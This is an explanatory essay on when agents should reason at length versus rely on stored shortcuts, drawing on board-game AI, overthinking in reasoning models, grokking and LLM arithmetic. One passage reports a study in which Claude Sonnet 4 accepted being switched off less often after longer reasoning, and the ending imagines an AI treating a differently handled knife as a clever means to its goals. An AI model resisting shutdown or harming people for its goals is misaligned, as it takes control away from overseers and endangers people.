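An agent can make the choice easier by keeping only a few methods. Psychologists often describe the human mind as having a fast, error-prone System 1 and a slow, accurate System 2. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) asked why there should be two systems "rather than, say, one or 93". In their model, extra systems let a mind match its effort to the problem more closely, but also make choosing between systems harder. An earlier version, *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), describes two of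 the settings they simulated: a single choice between two options, and planning a series of actions with uncertain results.

One study found that the best number of decision-making systems depends on how varied the environment is and how much effort it takes to choose between systems. When two systems were best, one was fast but made more errors, and the other was slow but accurate. Under a plausible range of conditions, the fast system did no deliberation.

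A repair shop illustrates the trade-off. It gets small, ordinary and large jobs equally often, and it can quote a price at a glance, after a short inspection or after a long one. The table shows its average profit after paying for any inspection.

| Method | Cost of inspection | Small job | Ordinary job | Large job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | $0 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Short inspection | $3 | $7 | $13 | $19 |
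| Long inspection | $6 | $4 | $11 | $25 |

If the shop uses one method for everything, the long inspection is best and earns $13.33 per job. With glances for small jobs and long inspections for the rest, it earns $15.33, and with all three methods it earns $16. But if deciding which method each job needs costs $1 per job for every method beyond the first, two methods are best, at $14.33. If it costs 50 cents, three are best, and if it costs $3, the shop should use the long inspection every time. A shop that got only ordinary jobs would need only the short inspection.

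This seems to support Tyre's third suggestion, because an agent that could choose between methods with very little effort would have many of them, and they would begin to look like a single adjustable process. But a faster agent also wastes less by thinking too long. If inspecting and choosing both cost a tenth as much, the shop should still keep two methods, glancing at small jobs and inspecting the others at length. Having the glance as an option would now gain the shop only 10 cents per job, instead of $1.

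Milli and colleagues argue that their result also holds for an agent that chooses between systems by habit rather than by reasoning. With more systems, the agent takes longer to learn which to use and makes serious mistakes in the meantime. They conclude that the inconsistency of human judgment might be a rational use of limited resources. Their simulations show that this is possible, but not that human minds evolved under the conditions in which two systems are best.

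### When does a stored answer pay for itself?

An agent can also combine careful reasoning with shortcuts by reasoning once and storing the result as a new shortcut. If the reasoning takes effort *F* and each use of the result yields *g* more than the old rule of thumb, measured in the same units, the total gain exceeds the effort once the agent has used the result more than *F*/*g* times.

The $2,000 statistician was too expensive for one house seller, who stood to gain only $900. An estate agent who gained $900 on each of many similar houses would make a profit from the third sale, and over fifty sales the calculation would cost her $40 per house. Careful reasoning can therefore be worthwhile for a long series of similar decisions even when it isn't for a single one.

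The same approach works for decisions about thinking. Once someone has found the best policy for the dispatcher, the dispatcher can use "stop when one result leads by two, or after five simulations" for every parcel with the same stakes and costs. Russell and Subramanian mention a general method by Russell and Wefald for doing parts of this metareasoning in advance, so that a system can quickly estimate the effect of each computation. A stored rule like this stops the regress in practice, and the agent can still re-examine the rule later.

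Storing answers works poorly when situations rarely repeat. If situations differ in 30 yes-or-no respects, a complete table of answers has about a billion entries. An agent that met a new combination every time would never reuse a stored answer, so the effort of storing them would be wasted.

Stored answers also become outdated. If the cost of keeping a house on the market rises from $200 a week to $800, the best acceptance price falls from $18,000 to $16,000. An estate agent who still holds out for $18,000 waits five weeks and nets $15,000 on average, compared with $16,000 if she used the new acceptance price. Even the crude $15,000 rule that her calculation replaced would net $15,900. A new calculation would gain her $1,000 a house, so paying $2,000 for it is worthwhile if she expects to sell more than two houses before the market changes again.

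If the market drifts steadily, she should recalculate at regular intervals. Suppose the stored price is exactly right for the first sale and loses her another *a* dollars with each sale after that. If she recalculates every *m* sales, her average cost per sale is

*F*/*m* + *a*(*m* − 1)/2,

which is lowest when *m* is about √(2*F*/*a*). With *F* at $2,000 and *a* at $10, she should recalculate every 20 sales. If a faster computer cuts the cost of the calculation to $20, she should do it every second sale, and once it costs less than $10 she should do it every time. For an agent that only gets better at reasoning, compiled shortcuts therefore have shorter and shorter lives until fresh reasoning replaces them.

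The result is different if the agent also makes decisions faster. House values change over time, so an agency that sells 100 times as many houses a week sees the market change only a hundredth as much between sales. The loss from using its stored price then grows by 10 cents with each sale instead of $10. At $20 per calculation, the agency should again recalculate every 20 sales, as the slow estate agent did. Compiled shortcuts remain worthwhile for a very capable agent if it makes similar decisions much faster than its circumstances change.

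## What happens when AI systems are given more time to think?

Researchers can directly test the value of thinking in AI systems by running the same trained program with more or less computation per answer. They call this computation test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Board games show its effect most clearly.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. The program can play the most probable move at once or use the network to guide a search through possible continuations.

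With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, which chose moves by instinct, without search, had a rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games, so with a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would almost never beat the version that searched. But the network's rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that searched with the help of 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion in 2015.

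The network learned that instinct from search. During training, search usually found better moves than the network's first choice, and the program kept adjusting the network to match the search results. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network's first choices were shortcuts that condensed the results of earlier searches. Search remained useful, because a better network also makes search more effective.

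### How much search can training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search could be replaced by more training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes using AlphaGo Zero's general method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and then varied how far they searched before each move. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the network was choosing moves without search.

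Suppose one program takes 1,000 units of computation to train and 15 units per move, while an equally strong one takes 10,000 units to train and one unit per move. The second program needs 9,000 more units of training but saves 14 units per move, so it has used less computation in total after 643 moves. A computer 1,000 times faster doesn't change that number, because it speeds up training and search equally. In this example, the extra training saves computation overall only if the agent uses it enough times, however fast the agent is.

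If Jones's rate held throughout, an agent would always minimize the total computation needed to reach a given strength by putting about 54% of it into training and the rest into play. An agent that expected to make 1,000 times as many moves should then train about 24 times as much and search about 1/42 as much before each move.

The exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute surprised Jones, who had thought of search at test time as needing much less compute than training. He thinks this is because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across every position that might come up. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) examines the same trade-off for language models, using test-time compute for repeated attempts at each question.

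All this holds playing strength fixed. A program designed to play as well as possible will use more training and more search until it plays perfectly. Jones's program reached perfect play on the 9×9 board after less than three hours of training on one graphics card, so neither could improve its play there any further. But each additional row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If that pattern continued, a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much computation as a 9×9 one, so search could still be useful to a more powerful machine on a larger board.

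### Chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to replace search in chess with a neural network. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. The resulting 15 billion or so evaluations would take one copy of Stockfish 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict those evaluations. In a game, the network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without working through the opponent's replies.

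The network had a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, but only 2,299 against other programs. The two groups of players may not be comparable, but a chess master who looked at the games thought the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which may be more damaging against programs than against people.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It often rated several moves as equally certain to win, and because it had no memory of a plan, it could switch between them until it drew or even lost. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five looked more than 99% certain to win and Stockfish agreed, so the player that reached grandmaster level did use some search.

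The network may also have looked ahead internally. Networks process a position in successive layers, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that deeper ones can learn to compute step by step from one layer to the next. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, one with eight layers solved 79.5% of chess puzzles, compared with 54.7% for one with two layers. A system that plays without explicit search may therefore be more than the "pile of overlapping heuristics" that Tyre took GPT-4 to be.

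Ruoss and colleagues also say their networks are too slow to be practical in computer tournaments that limit computation. A compiled shortcut saves no time if using it takes longer than working out the answer.

They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. Both use a policy network to propose moves and a value network to estimate the chance of winning.

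| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's value network alone was almost as strong as AlphaZero with search. Adding search still improved Leela by 440 points, compared with 478 for AlphaZero. Search was therefore almost as useful to the program with much better intuition, although this comparison covers only two programs, which were trained differently.

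Chess networks have kept getting better at choosing moves without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy network, and that won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. The top engines still use search, however. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17, which combines search with a small neural network for judging positions, as the strongest engine.

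Extensive search can also fail to make up for poor judgment. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela escaped from a lost position by building a fortress, a defensive setup the opponent can't break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated itself as clearly winning. Its rating stayed for over 100 moves at a level that normally means a better than 99% chance of victory, but the game ended in a draw. Leela was searching too, but its network was better at judging this kind of position.

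### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words. On hard problems, longer reasoning usually helps a lot. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. Its accuracy rose from 28% with 500 tokens to 56% with 12,000.

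*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating all test-time compute alike. A model can extend one chain of reasoning, write several complete answers and take a vote, or search among partial answers, and each method fails in different ways. In all the experiments where extra thinking did harm, the model was extending a single chain.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks of this kind in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest task, they told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. They told the model how much to reason in the controlled version and left the amount up to the model in the natural version. For the natural version, they collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter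 and longer reasoning.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning and about 85–90% with long reasoning, in both versions. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with longer reasoning when there were five distractors, but only in the natural version. That is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because a model that is already confused may write more as a result. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

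The models' written reasoning suggests that they went wrong by trying to use everything in the question. They noticed the irrelevant details and considered the simple answer, but then went back to the details. In another test, Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and started on its complicated solution. When the experimenters added more distractors, o3 did better, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. Long reasoning is therefore not always careful, because a superficial cue can trigger a long calculation.

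In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sounded plausible but predicted little. Showing it eight or sixteen examples of other students and their grades largely corrected the model's poor prior.

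These results show that longer reasoning can make performance worse, but they don't show that this happens often. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and some models held steady or improved even on the tasks the researchers designed. On logic puzzles where the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, Opus 4 first improved as reasoning got longer, then got worse, then recovered.

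Extra reasoning also changed some answers that training seems to have made automatic. When asked whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. Without reasoning, it tended to dismiss the question by denying any preference about its own survival. For o3, the figure rose from 72% to 76%. Most other safety tests showed no clear trend. Questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what a system would do, but the Sonnet result at least illustrates Tyre's question about whether a trained aversion survives further thought.

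### Forcing a model to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made small versions of DeepSeek R1 reason for longer than they normally would. Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning, the experimenters blocked the stop signal and inserted the word "Wait". In one series of mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

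They attribute the rise and fall in accuracy to the spread of the model's answers, which grows with repeated prompting. A little more variety helps a model that would otherwise settle on a wrong answer, but a lot more makes right answers less likely. They call the early improvement an illusion because the model isn't reasoning any better, though a user would still get more correct answers.

With the same number of tokens, Ghosal and colleagues got up to 22% higher accuracy by having the model attempt each problem several times independently and taking the most common answer than by forcing it to continue a single chain of reasoning. The computation was therefore useful when divided among separate attempts, which is the method the driver used to choose between a bridge and a tunnel.

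In principle, extra thinking never has to lower accuracy. A system could save the answer it had after 1,100 tokens and return to it unless it found good reason to change, which is the idea behind Good's theorem. A fall in accuracy therefore points to a defect in how the model reasons or weighs its conclusions. Better training might remove that defect, but the extra thinking would still use computation.

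### Wasted thinking and harmful thinking

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose reasoning from harmful reasoning. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step and made the model answer immediately, which revealed the first point at which it could answer correctly. They called any reasoning after that point verbose if the model's final answer was still right, and harmful if it was wrong.

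The tests mainly covered models that answer questions about pictures. Results for one of these models, R1-VL, show how much the value of reasoning depends on the task.

| Task | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding diagrams (AI2D) | 79.6% | 80.3% | 12 |
| Mathematics with pictures (MathVerse) | 26.2% | 52.8% | 46 |

The break-even stake is worth about 1,700 steps of computation for the diagrams but only about 170 for the mathematics. At any stake in between, this model should answer the diagram questions immediately but reason before answering the mathematics questions.

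Caldarella and colleagues calculate that stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy on the mathematics to 68.5%. No real system can do this, because it would have to know the right answer already. The figure may also include lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options ten times would have a 94% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to write its own answer (24% of questions) than when it chose from a list (11%), even though lucky guesses should be rarer without a list. This answers only part of the objection, because a model that wavers between two candidate answers would still look as if it had once solved the problem.

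In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on mathematics, science and programming. Each model reasoned through every question 16 times. They cut each chain of reasoning roughly every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64% of the tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was nine percentage points below the peak.

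The nine points probably overstate the harm, because the peak is the highest of many imprecise measurements. Suppose a model were right half the time at each of 33 cuts, so that further thinking made no difference. With 16 answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy would be about 75% on average, and accuracy would appear to fall 25 points by the final answer. This error is smaller when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

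A larger share of wasted tokens did not mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems that are fairly easy for these models, 79% of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy fell by only two points. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, 61% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

The differences between models are more useful for judging what greater capability would change.

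| Model | Parameters | Accuracy lost after the peak | Share of tokens after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 7 billion | 13.4 points | 67% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 14 billion | 9.5 points | 65% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 32 billion | 8.9 points | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 9.1 points | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 5.6 points | 74% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 7.7 points | 41% |

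In both families with more than one size, the larger models lost less accuracy but spent about as large a share of their tokens after accuracy peaked. Some of the smaller loss may come from more consistent answers, which reduce measurement error. The results fit the view that harmful overthinking goes away as models improve, while wasted thinking is more persistent. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS wasted far less than models of similar size, so the waste also depends on training.

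Training also affects how much extra thinking reduces accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared two 32-billion-parameter models that were trained differently. When they raised the token limit from 12,000 to 16,000, one model lost 0.9 points of accuracy and the other lost 1.8. *Know When to Stop* (2026) proposes training a model to avoid the kinds of self-questioning that lead to wrong answers while keeping the kinds that correct mistakes. The proposal starts from the observation that a small model's longer answers to competition problems were less often right, though harder problems would produce that pattern even if the extra thinking did no harm.

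### Can a model tell when to stop?

The best length of reasoning varies a lot between problems. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens of reasoning on easy mathematics problems and about 8,000 on the hardest. A single token limit therefore either wastes computation on easy problems or stops the reasoning too early on hard ones.

Even a crude limit can greatly reduce the amount of reasoning. On the competition problems, halving the limit from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 lowered accuracy only from 54.9% to 53.8%. Whether the reduction is worth the lost accuracy depends on what is at stake, as it did for the insurance office.

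Zhou and colleagues also studied cases where a model abandons a right answer. In one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had suggested that it might have counted some cases twice, and it changed its answer to 198. They read 80 such changes and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. Their estimate that this becomes the main effect at about 7,000 tokens is doubtful, because they count 61 changes from right to wrong and only 43 from wrong to right between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, yet report higher accuracy at 16,000 than at 8,000.

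A system can control its reasoning by deciding beforehand whether to reason at all, setting a limit for each question, or monitoring its reasoning and stopping when more seems pointless. Guan and colleagues worked out how well each approach could do with perfect hindsight. Stopping along the way did best, and the simple choice between thinking and not thinking did worst. This ranking was almost inevitable, because a system that can stop anywhere can also stop at the start, at a set limit or at the end. More informatively, they also tested one published method of each kind, and all of them fell well short of the ideal.

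Real stopping rules are also better at reducing wasteful reasoning than harmful reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping early cut verbose reasoning by up to half but did not reduce harmful reasoning. This would be expected if the rules can detect whether an answer has settled but not whether it is right.

Models that choose their own length of reasoning have not learned to do it well either. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models reasoned longer as problems became more complex, but reasoned less on the hardest ones, even with plenty of tokens left. Another study in the review found that the length of reasoning often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data more than how much computation it needs. Models seem to choose how long to reason by a rough learned habit. The 2026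 experiments described here all used open-weight models, so they can't show how much better the leading closed models of late 2026 are at this.

Sometimes no amount of reasoning will help, because the model lacks a fact. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) points out that a longer chain of reasoning only draws further conclusions from the question and what the model learned in training. A model that has written a program can reread it for thousands of tokens, or it can run the program to see whether it works. Running it provides new evidence and may take much less computation.

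A better stopping rule could therefore save the computation that Guan and colleagues count as waste, but it would not make the model rely on instinct. If 64% of an average chain is unnecessary, the other 36% may still be careful reasoning. The clearest support for the claim that instinct takes less computation than correct reasoning comes from questions like R1-VL's diagrams, where an immediate answer was almost as good as a reasoned one.

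More capable models may be able to answer more questions without long reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the best length of reasoning became shorter as models became more capable. A stronger model can answer at once what a weaker one has to work out, as Leela's newer network can choose good moves without search. It can then use the time it saves on problems the weaker model could not have solved at all, which may require long reasoning.

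## When is a general principle cheaper than a collection of shortcuts?

An agent that can answer at once usually did the work earlier, when it learned the shortcut. Each shortcut takes little effort to use, but an agent that relies on shortcuts needs many of them. It has to learn and store each one, find it at the right moment, and correct it when circumstances change. A principle takes more effort at each use but covers every case. If more capable agents face more kinds of problem, principles could therefore take them less total effort than shortcuts.

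### Running cost and storage cost

Someone can multiply two numbers by long multiplication or by looking up the answer in a table. The table is a shortcut because it skips the working. It always takes less effort per use, but the space needed to store it grows very quickly with the size of the numbers.

| Digits in each number | Entries in a full table | Single-digit products in long multiplication |
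|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 million | 9 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 100 |

Long multiplication needs only the one-digit table and a short set of instructions, however long the numbers are.

Before anyone can use the full table, somebody has to work out its entries. Suppose it takes *c* steps to work out a product, *s* steps to store it and *l* steps to look it up. For *N* entries and *U* uses, the table takes *N*(*c* + *s*) + *Ul* steps in total and long multiplication takes *Uc*. Long multiplication is cheaper when

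*U*/*N* < (*c* + *s*)/(*c* − *l*).

The left side is the number of times the average entry gets used. The right side is always more than 1, so a full table is never worth making if the average entry would be used only once. For three-digit numbers, if *c* is 20, *s* is 8 and *l* is 6, the right side is 2, and the table saves work only after two million multiplications. A shopkeeper who did 100 a day would take 55 years to do that many.

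A faster computer can make a larger multiplication table worth building, but the table will cover only slightly longer numbers. Doing 1,000 times as many multiplications can justify about 1,000 times as many entries, which is enough for numbers one and a half digits longer.

An agent uses the least memory and computation when it stores answers to cases that keep coming up and works out the rest with a general procedure. A baker who sells a dozen rolls at 35 cents each every morning soon remembers that they come to $4.20. Even long multiplication, a general procedure, relies on 100 memorised products that people use constantly. An agent that made a trillion decisions a day would find many more cases worth storing than a person does, even if they were a tiny share of the cases it could meet.

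A shortcut can also cover many cases if it doesn't have to be exact. Rounding each number to one digit turns 226 × 68 into 200 × 70. This works for numbers of any length, but here the answer is 9% too low. The storage argument is therefore much stronger against a collection of narrow, accurate shortcuts than against a single crude one.

Correcting shortcuts can also take more work than correcting a principle. Suppose a shop sells 5,000 products and prints each price with sales tax included. If the tax rate changes and each new label takes 30 seconds, relabelling takes about 42 hours, whereas a shop that adds the tax at the till only has to change one number.

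### Networks that stop memorising

Neural networks sometimes switch from stored answers to a general rule during training. In grokking, a network first gets all its training examples right but does badly on new ones, then learns to get the new ones right too after much more training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied this mainly with small networks that added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. Each network trained on some of the 12,769 possible addition problems and was tested on the rest.

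Varma and colleagues propose that the network contains two competing mechanisms, or circuits. One memorises the training examples. The other applies a general method, which earlier researchers had identified as a form of trigonometry. The network learns to memorise sooner, but training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. It minimises

prediction error + *α* × ½ × (parameter norm)²,

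where the parameter norm measures the overall size of the network's parameters and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it can give confident right answers with a small norm. Each new training example adds to what the memorising circuit has to store, while the general circuit already gets it right. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit is more efficient, and training gradually strengthens it at the other's expense.

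To test this, they trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on so much data that nearly all of the output came from the general circuit. As the amount of data grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, while the general ones did not.

The theory also predicted that networks could lose the general method after learning it, which nobody had reported. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the method from all the sums and kept training them on a small selection. When the selection was below a certain size, the networks lost the method and their accuracy on other sums fell almost to zero. As the theory predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not change this threshold. So even a network that has learned the right principle can go back to stored answers if it is then trained on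 only a few cases.

"Efficiency" here refers to the size of the parameters, not the time taken to answer. A standard network of this kind performs the same operations whatever its parameters are, so neither circuit takes less computation to run. The experiments therefore support the part of the argument about storage, but they don't show that a principle can be as quick to use as a shortcut in general. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay.

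Later experiments suggest that varied experience matters more than capacity. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how quickly simple networks grokked clock arithmetic. Training on 41% more data halved the time, while doubling the network's width shortened it only by a factor of 1.2. At that rate, halving the time would take a network about 13 times as wide.

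Extra capacity can even help the memorising shortcut at first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising, and finds that generalisation starts to lag behind only once a network is large enough. The size needed depends on the number of hours on the clock. Its fitted formulas, extrapolated from clocks of up to 139 hours, predict that no network of any size would consistently generalise late beyond about 168 hours, where there is also more data to memorise. More data may not always help, however, since *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports a "sweet spot" in the amount of data for another algorithmic task.

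### How language models do arithmetic

Large language models might be expected to learn a general method too, because they have far more capacity than these small networks and their training data contain plenty of arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for one in four openly available models, including two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and had them answer immediately. To find which parts of the network mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem and checked how the answer changed.

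Researchers found what they call a "bag of heuristics". In the smaller Llama model, one neuron (a simple computing unit) responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range a little more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. When the answer is 158, no single neuron identifies it, but together they make it likely enough that the model outputs it.

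Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this kind. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by only 29 points on average, because other heuristics still supported the right answer. In a model called Pythia, accuracy fell almost to zero when they instead disabled 25 neurons per layer that were relevant to a particular problem.

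This arrangement takes much less storage than a table. About 500,000 additions of whole numbers have a total of 1,000 or less, which is roughly 160 for each important neuron. Overlapping rules can also answer new problems that fit the old patterns. The model still makes mistakes, but this doesn't seem to be because it lacks rules. It had more relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but they supported the right answer slightly less.

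A general method did not replace the heuristics later in training either. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia at intervals from the point where it first did arithmetic well, and found the same kind of mechanism throughout. This is consistent with the work on grokking, because Varma and colleagues expect a sudden switch only when there is no intermediate between memorising and the general method, and a bag of heuristics is an intermediate. A language model also has to learn spelling, grammar and many facts, so it may gain little from perfecting its arithmetic.

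Language models may still be able to learn the principle. The models in this study process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to use the digit-by-digit method taught in school. Researchers also disagree about what the neurons are doing. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a mechanism closer to the general method in the grokking experiments, while Nikankin and colleagues regard such trigonometric patterns as only part of the mechanism.

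*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the heuristic account to comparisons between measurements with units. It warns that its methods describe a model's behaviour in simplified form and don't uniquely identify the mechanism. A set of rules that fits the answers might therefore be a rough description of something more systematic.

### Shortcuts that slow a planner down

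A large collection of shortcuts can also take more computation to use, because the agent has to find the right one. Researchers met this difficulty in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a program that planned by searching through possible actions. It learned rules to shorten later searches. One rule for building a tower with block A on B and B on C was to put B on C first, because otherwise the program would have to take A off again.

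As Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, pointed out, such rules help only if their total benefit exceeds the total cost of checking whether they apply. Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give the formula PRODIGY used to judge a rule:

utility = average saving × how often the rule applies − average cost of checking it.

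Suppose a rule takes one millisecond to check and saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, which happens one time in 100. Each check saves half a millisecond on average but takes one, so the program would be faster without the rule. Checking 1,000 such rules would slow the program by half a second on average. If a rule applied one time in 20, each check would save a net 1.5 milliseconds on average, and the rule would be worth keeping.

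A faster computer doesn't change which rules are worth keeping, because it speeds up the search and the check equally.

A program can slow down as it learns more, which is called the utility problem. Chaudhry and Holder found that their program's solving time first fell as it learned rules and then rose. Solving time was lowest after fewer than five training problems, so a small number of rules provided most of the benefit in the domains they studied.

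How well this kind of learning works depends on the structure of the problems. According to *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, PRODIGY's method relies on finding explanations that are not recursive, meaning they don't refer back to themselves. The explanation of how to clear a block at the bottom of a pile is recursive, because it involves clearing the block on top of it and then removing that one. A program that learned a separate rule for each height of pile would need more rules as the piles got taller, while the recursive principle covers all heights.

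Better ways of finding rules can reduce the problem. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* shows that standard matching methods slowed down as programs learned more rules, up to 113,938 in one case. With an improved method, five of seven test programs learned more than 100,000 rules without a significant increase in matching time. So the utility problem comes partly from poor indexing, and a capable agent might be able to store a great many shortcuts without slowing down.

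An ordinary neural network doesn't have to search for the right heuristic, because it runs all its neurons on every input. But this means it uses compute on every heuristic each time it answers, so its subtraction neurons run even when it is writing a poem.

### How rigid is the digger wasp?

Shortcuts may also fail in situations they were not made for. The usual example is *Sphex*, a digger wasp that stings a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the popular version, she repeats this endlessly and never pulls the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour.

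The story has not held up well. Keijzer (2013) traced it in *The Sphex story* to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's cricket 40 times and got the same response every time. But Fabre's 1879 book also described another colony whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Two American naturalists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, tested a wasp that changed her behaviour after four to seven repetitions. A popular book of 1963 left out these results, and philosophers and cognitive scientists copied its version for decades.

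The best evidence comes from Jane Brockmann's 1985 study, in which she moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, and ten eventually dragged the prey in instead. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So only some wasps show this rigidity.

The repetition may also be more sensible than it looks. Some species turn round inside the burrow before pulling the prey in, and Brockmann thought prey could get stuck if a wasp pulled it in backwards. Wasps can find new solutions too. One wasp of a related genus, nesting on a steep slope, lost hold of her caterpillar six times as she turned round. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it in the middle, pulled it above the opening and held it back with her legs while she turned.

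Even a completely rigid routine could serve a wasp better than reasoning. Suppose that something moves the cricket at the wrong moment at one nest in 1,000, and that a rigid wasp then loses a cricket that took her an hour to catch. Her rigidity loses her an average of 3.6 seconds per nest, so reasoning would be worthwhile only if it took less time than that. On a slope where prey slipped away at one nest in ten, reasoning could take up to six minutes per nest and still be worthwhile. The argument from novelty is therefore strong only for agents that often meet unfamiliar situations or stand to lose a lot in them.

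### Does generality require a model and search?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth treated the divide between hard-coded urges and planning from a model as the same as the one between "sphex-ish" (wasp-like) intelligence and general intelligence. Real wasps make this divide look less sharp, but his argument doesn't depend on them. An agent that relies on separate responses has nothing to go on in a situation it has no response for, whereas an agent with a model can work out what would happen.

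In Tyre's example of how badly narrow rules could fail, an AI system might learn not to stab people with pine-handled steel knives, yet treat using a birch-handled one as a clever way to achieve its goals. With ten kinds of weapon, ten materials and ten settings, it would need 1,000 aversions, while one principle against violating people's bodily autonomy would cover them all.

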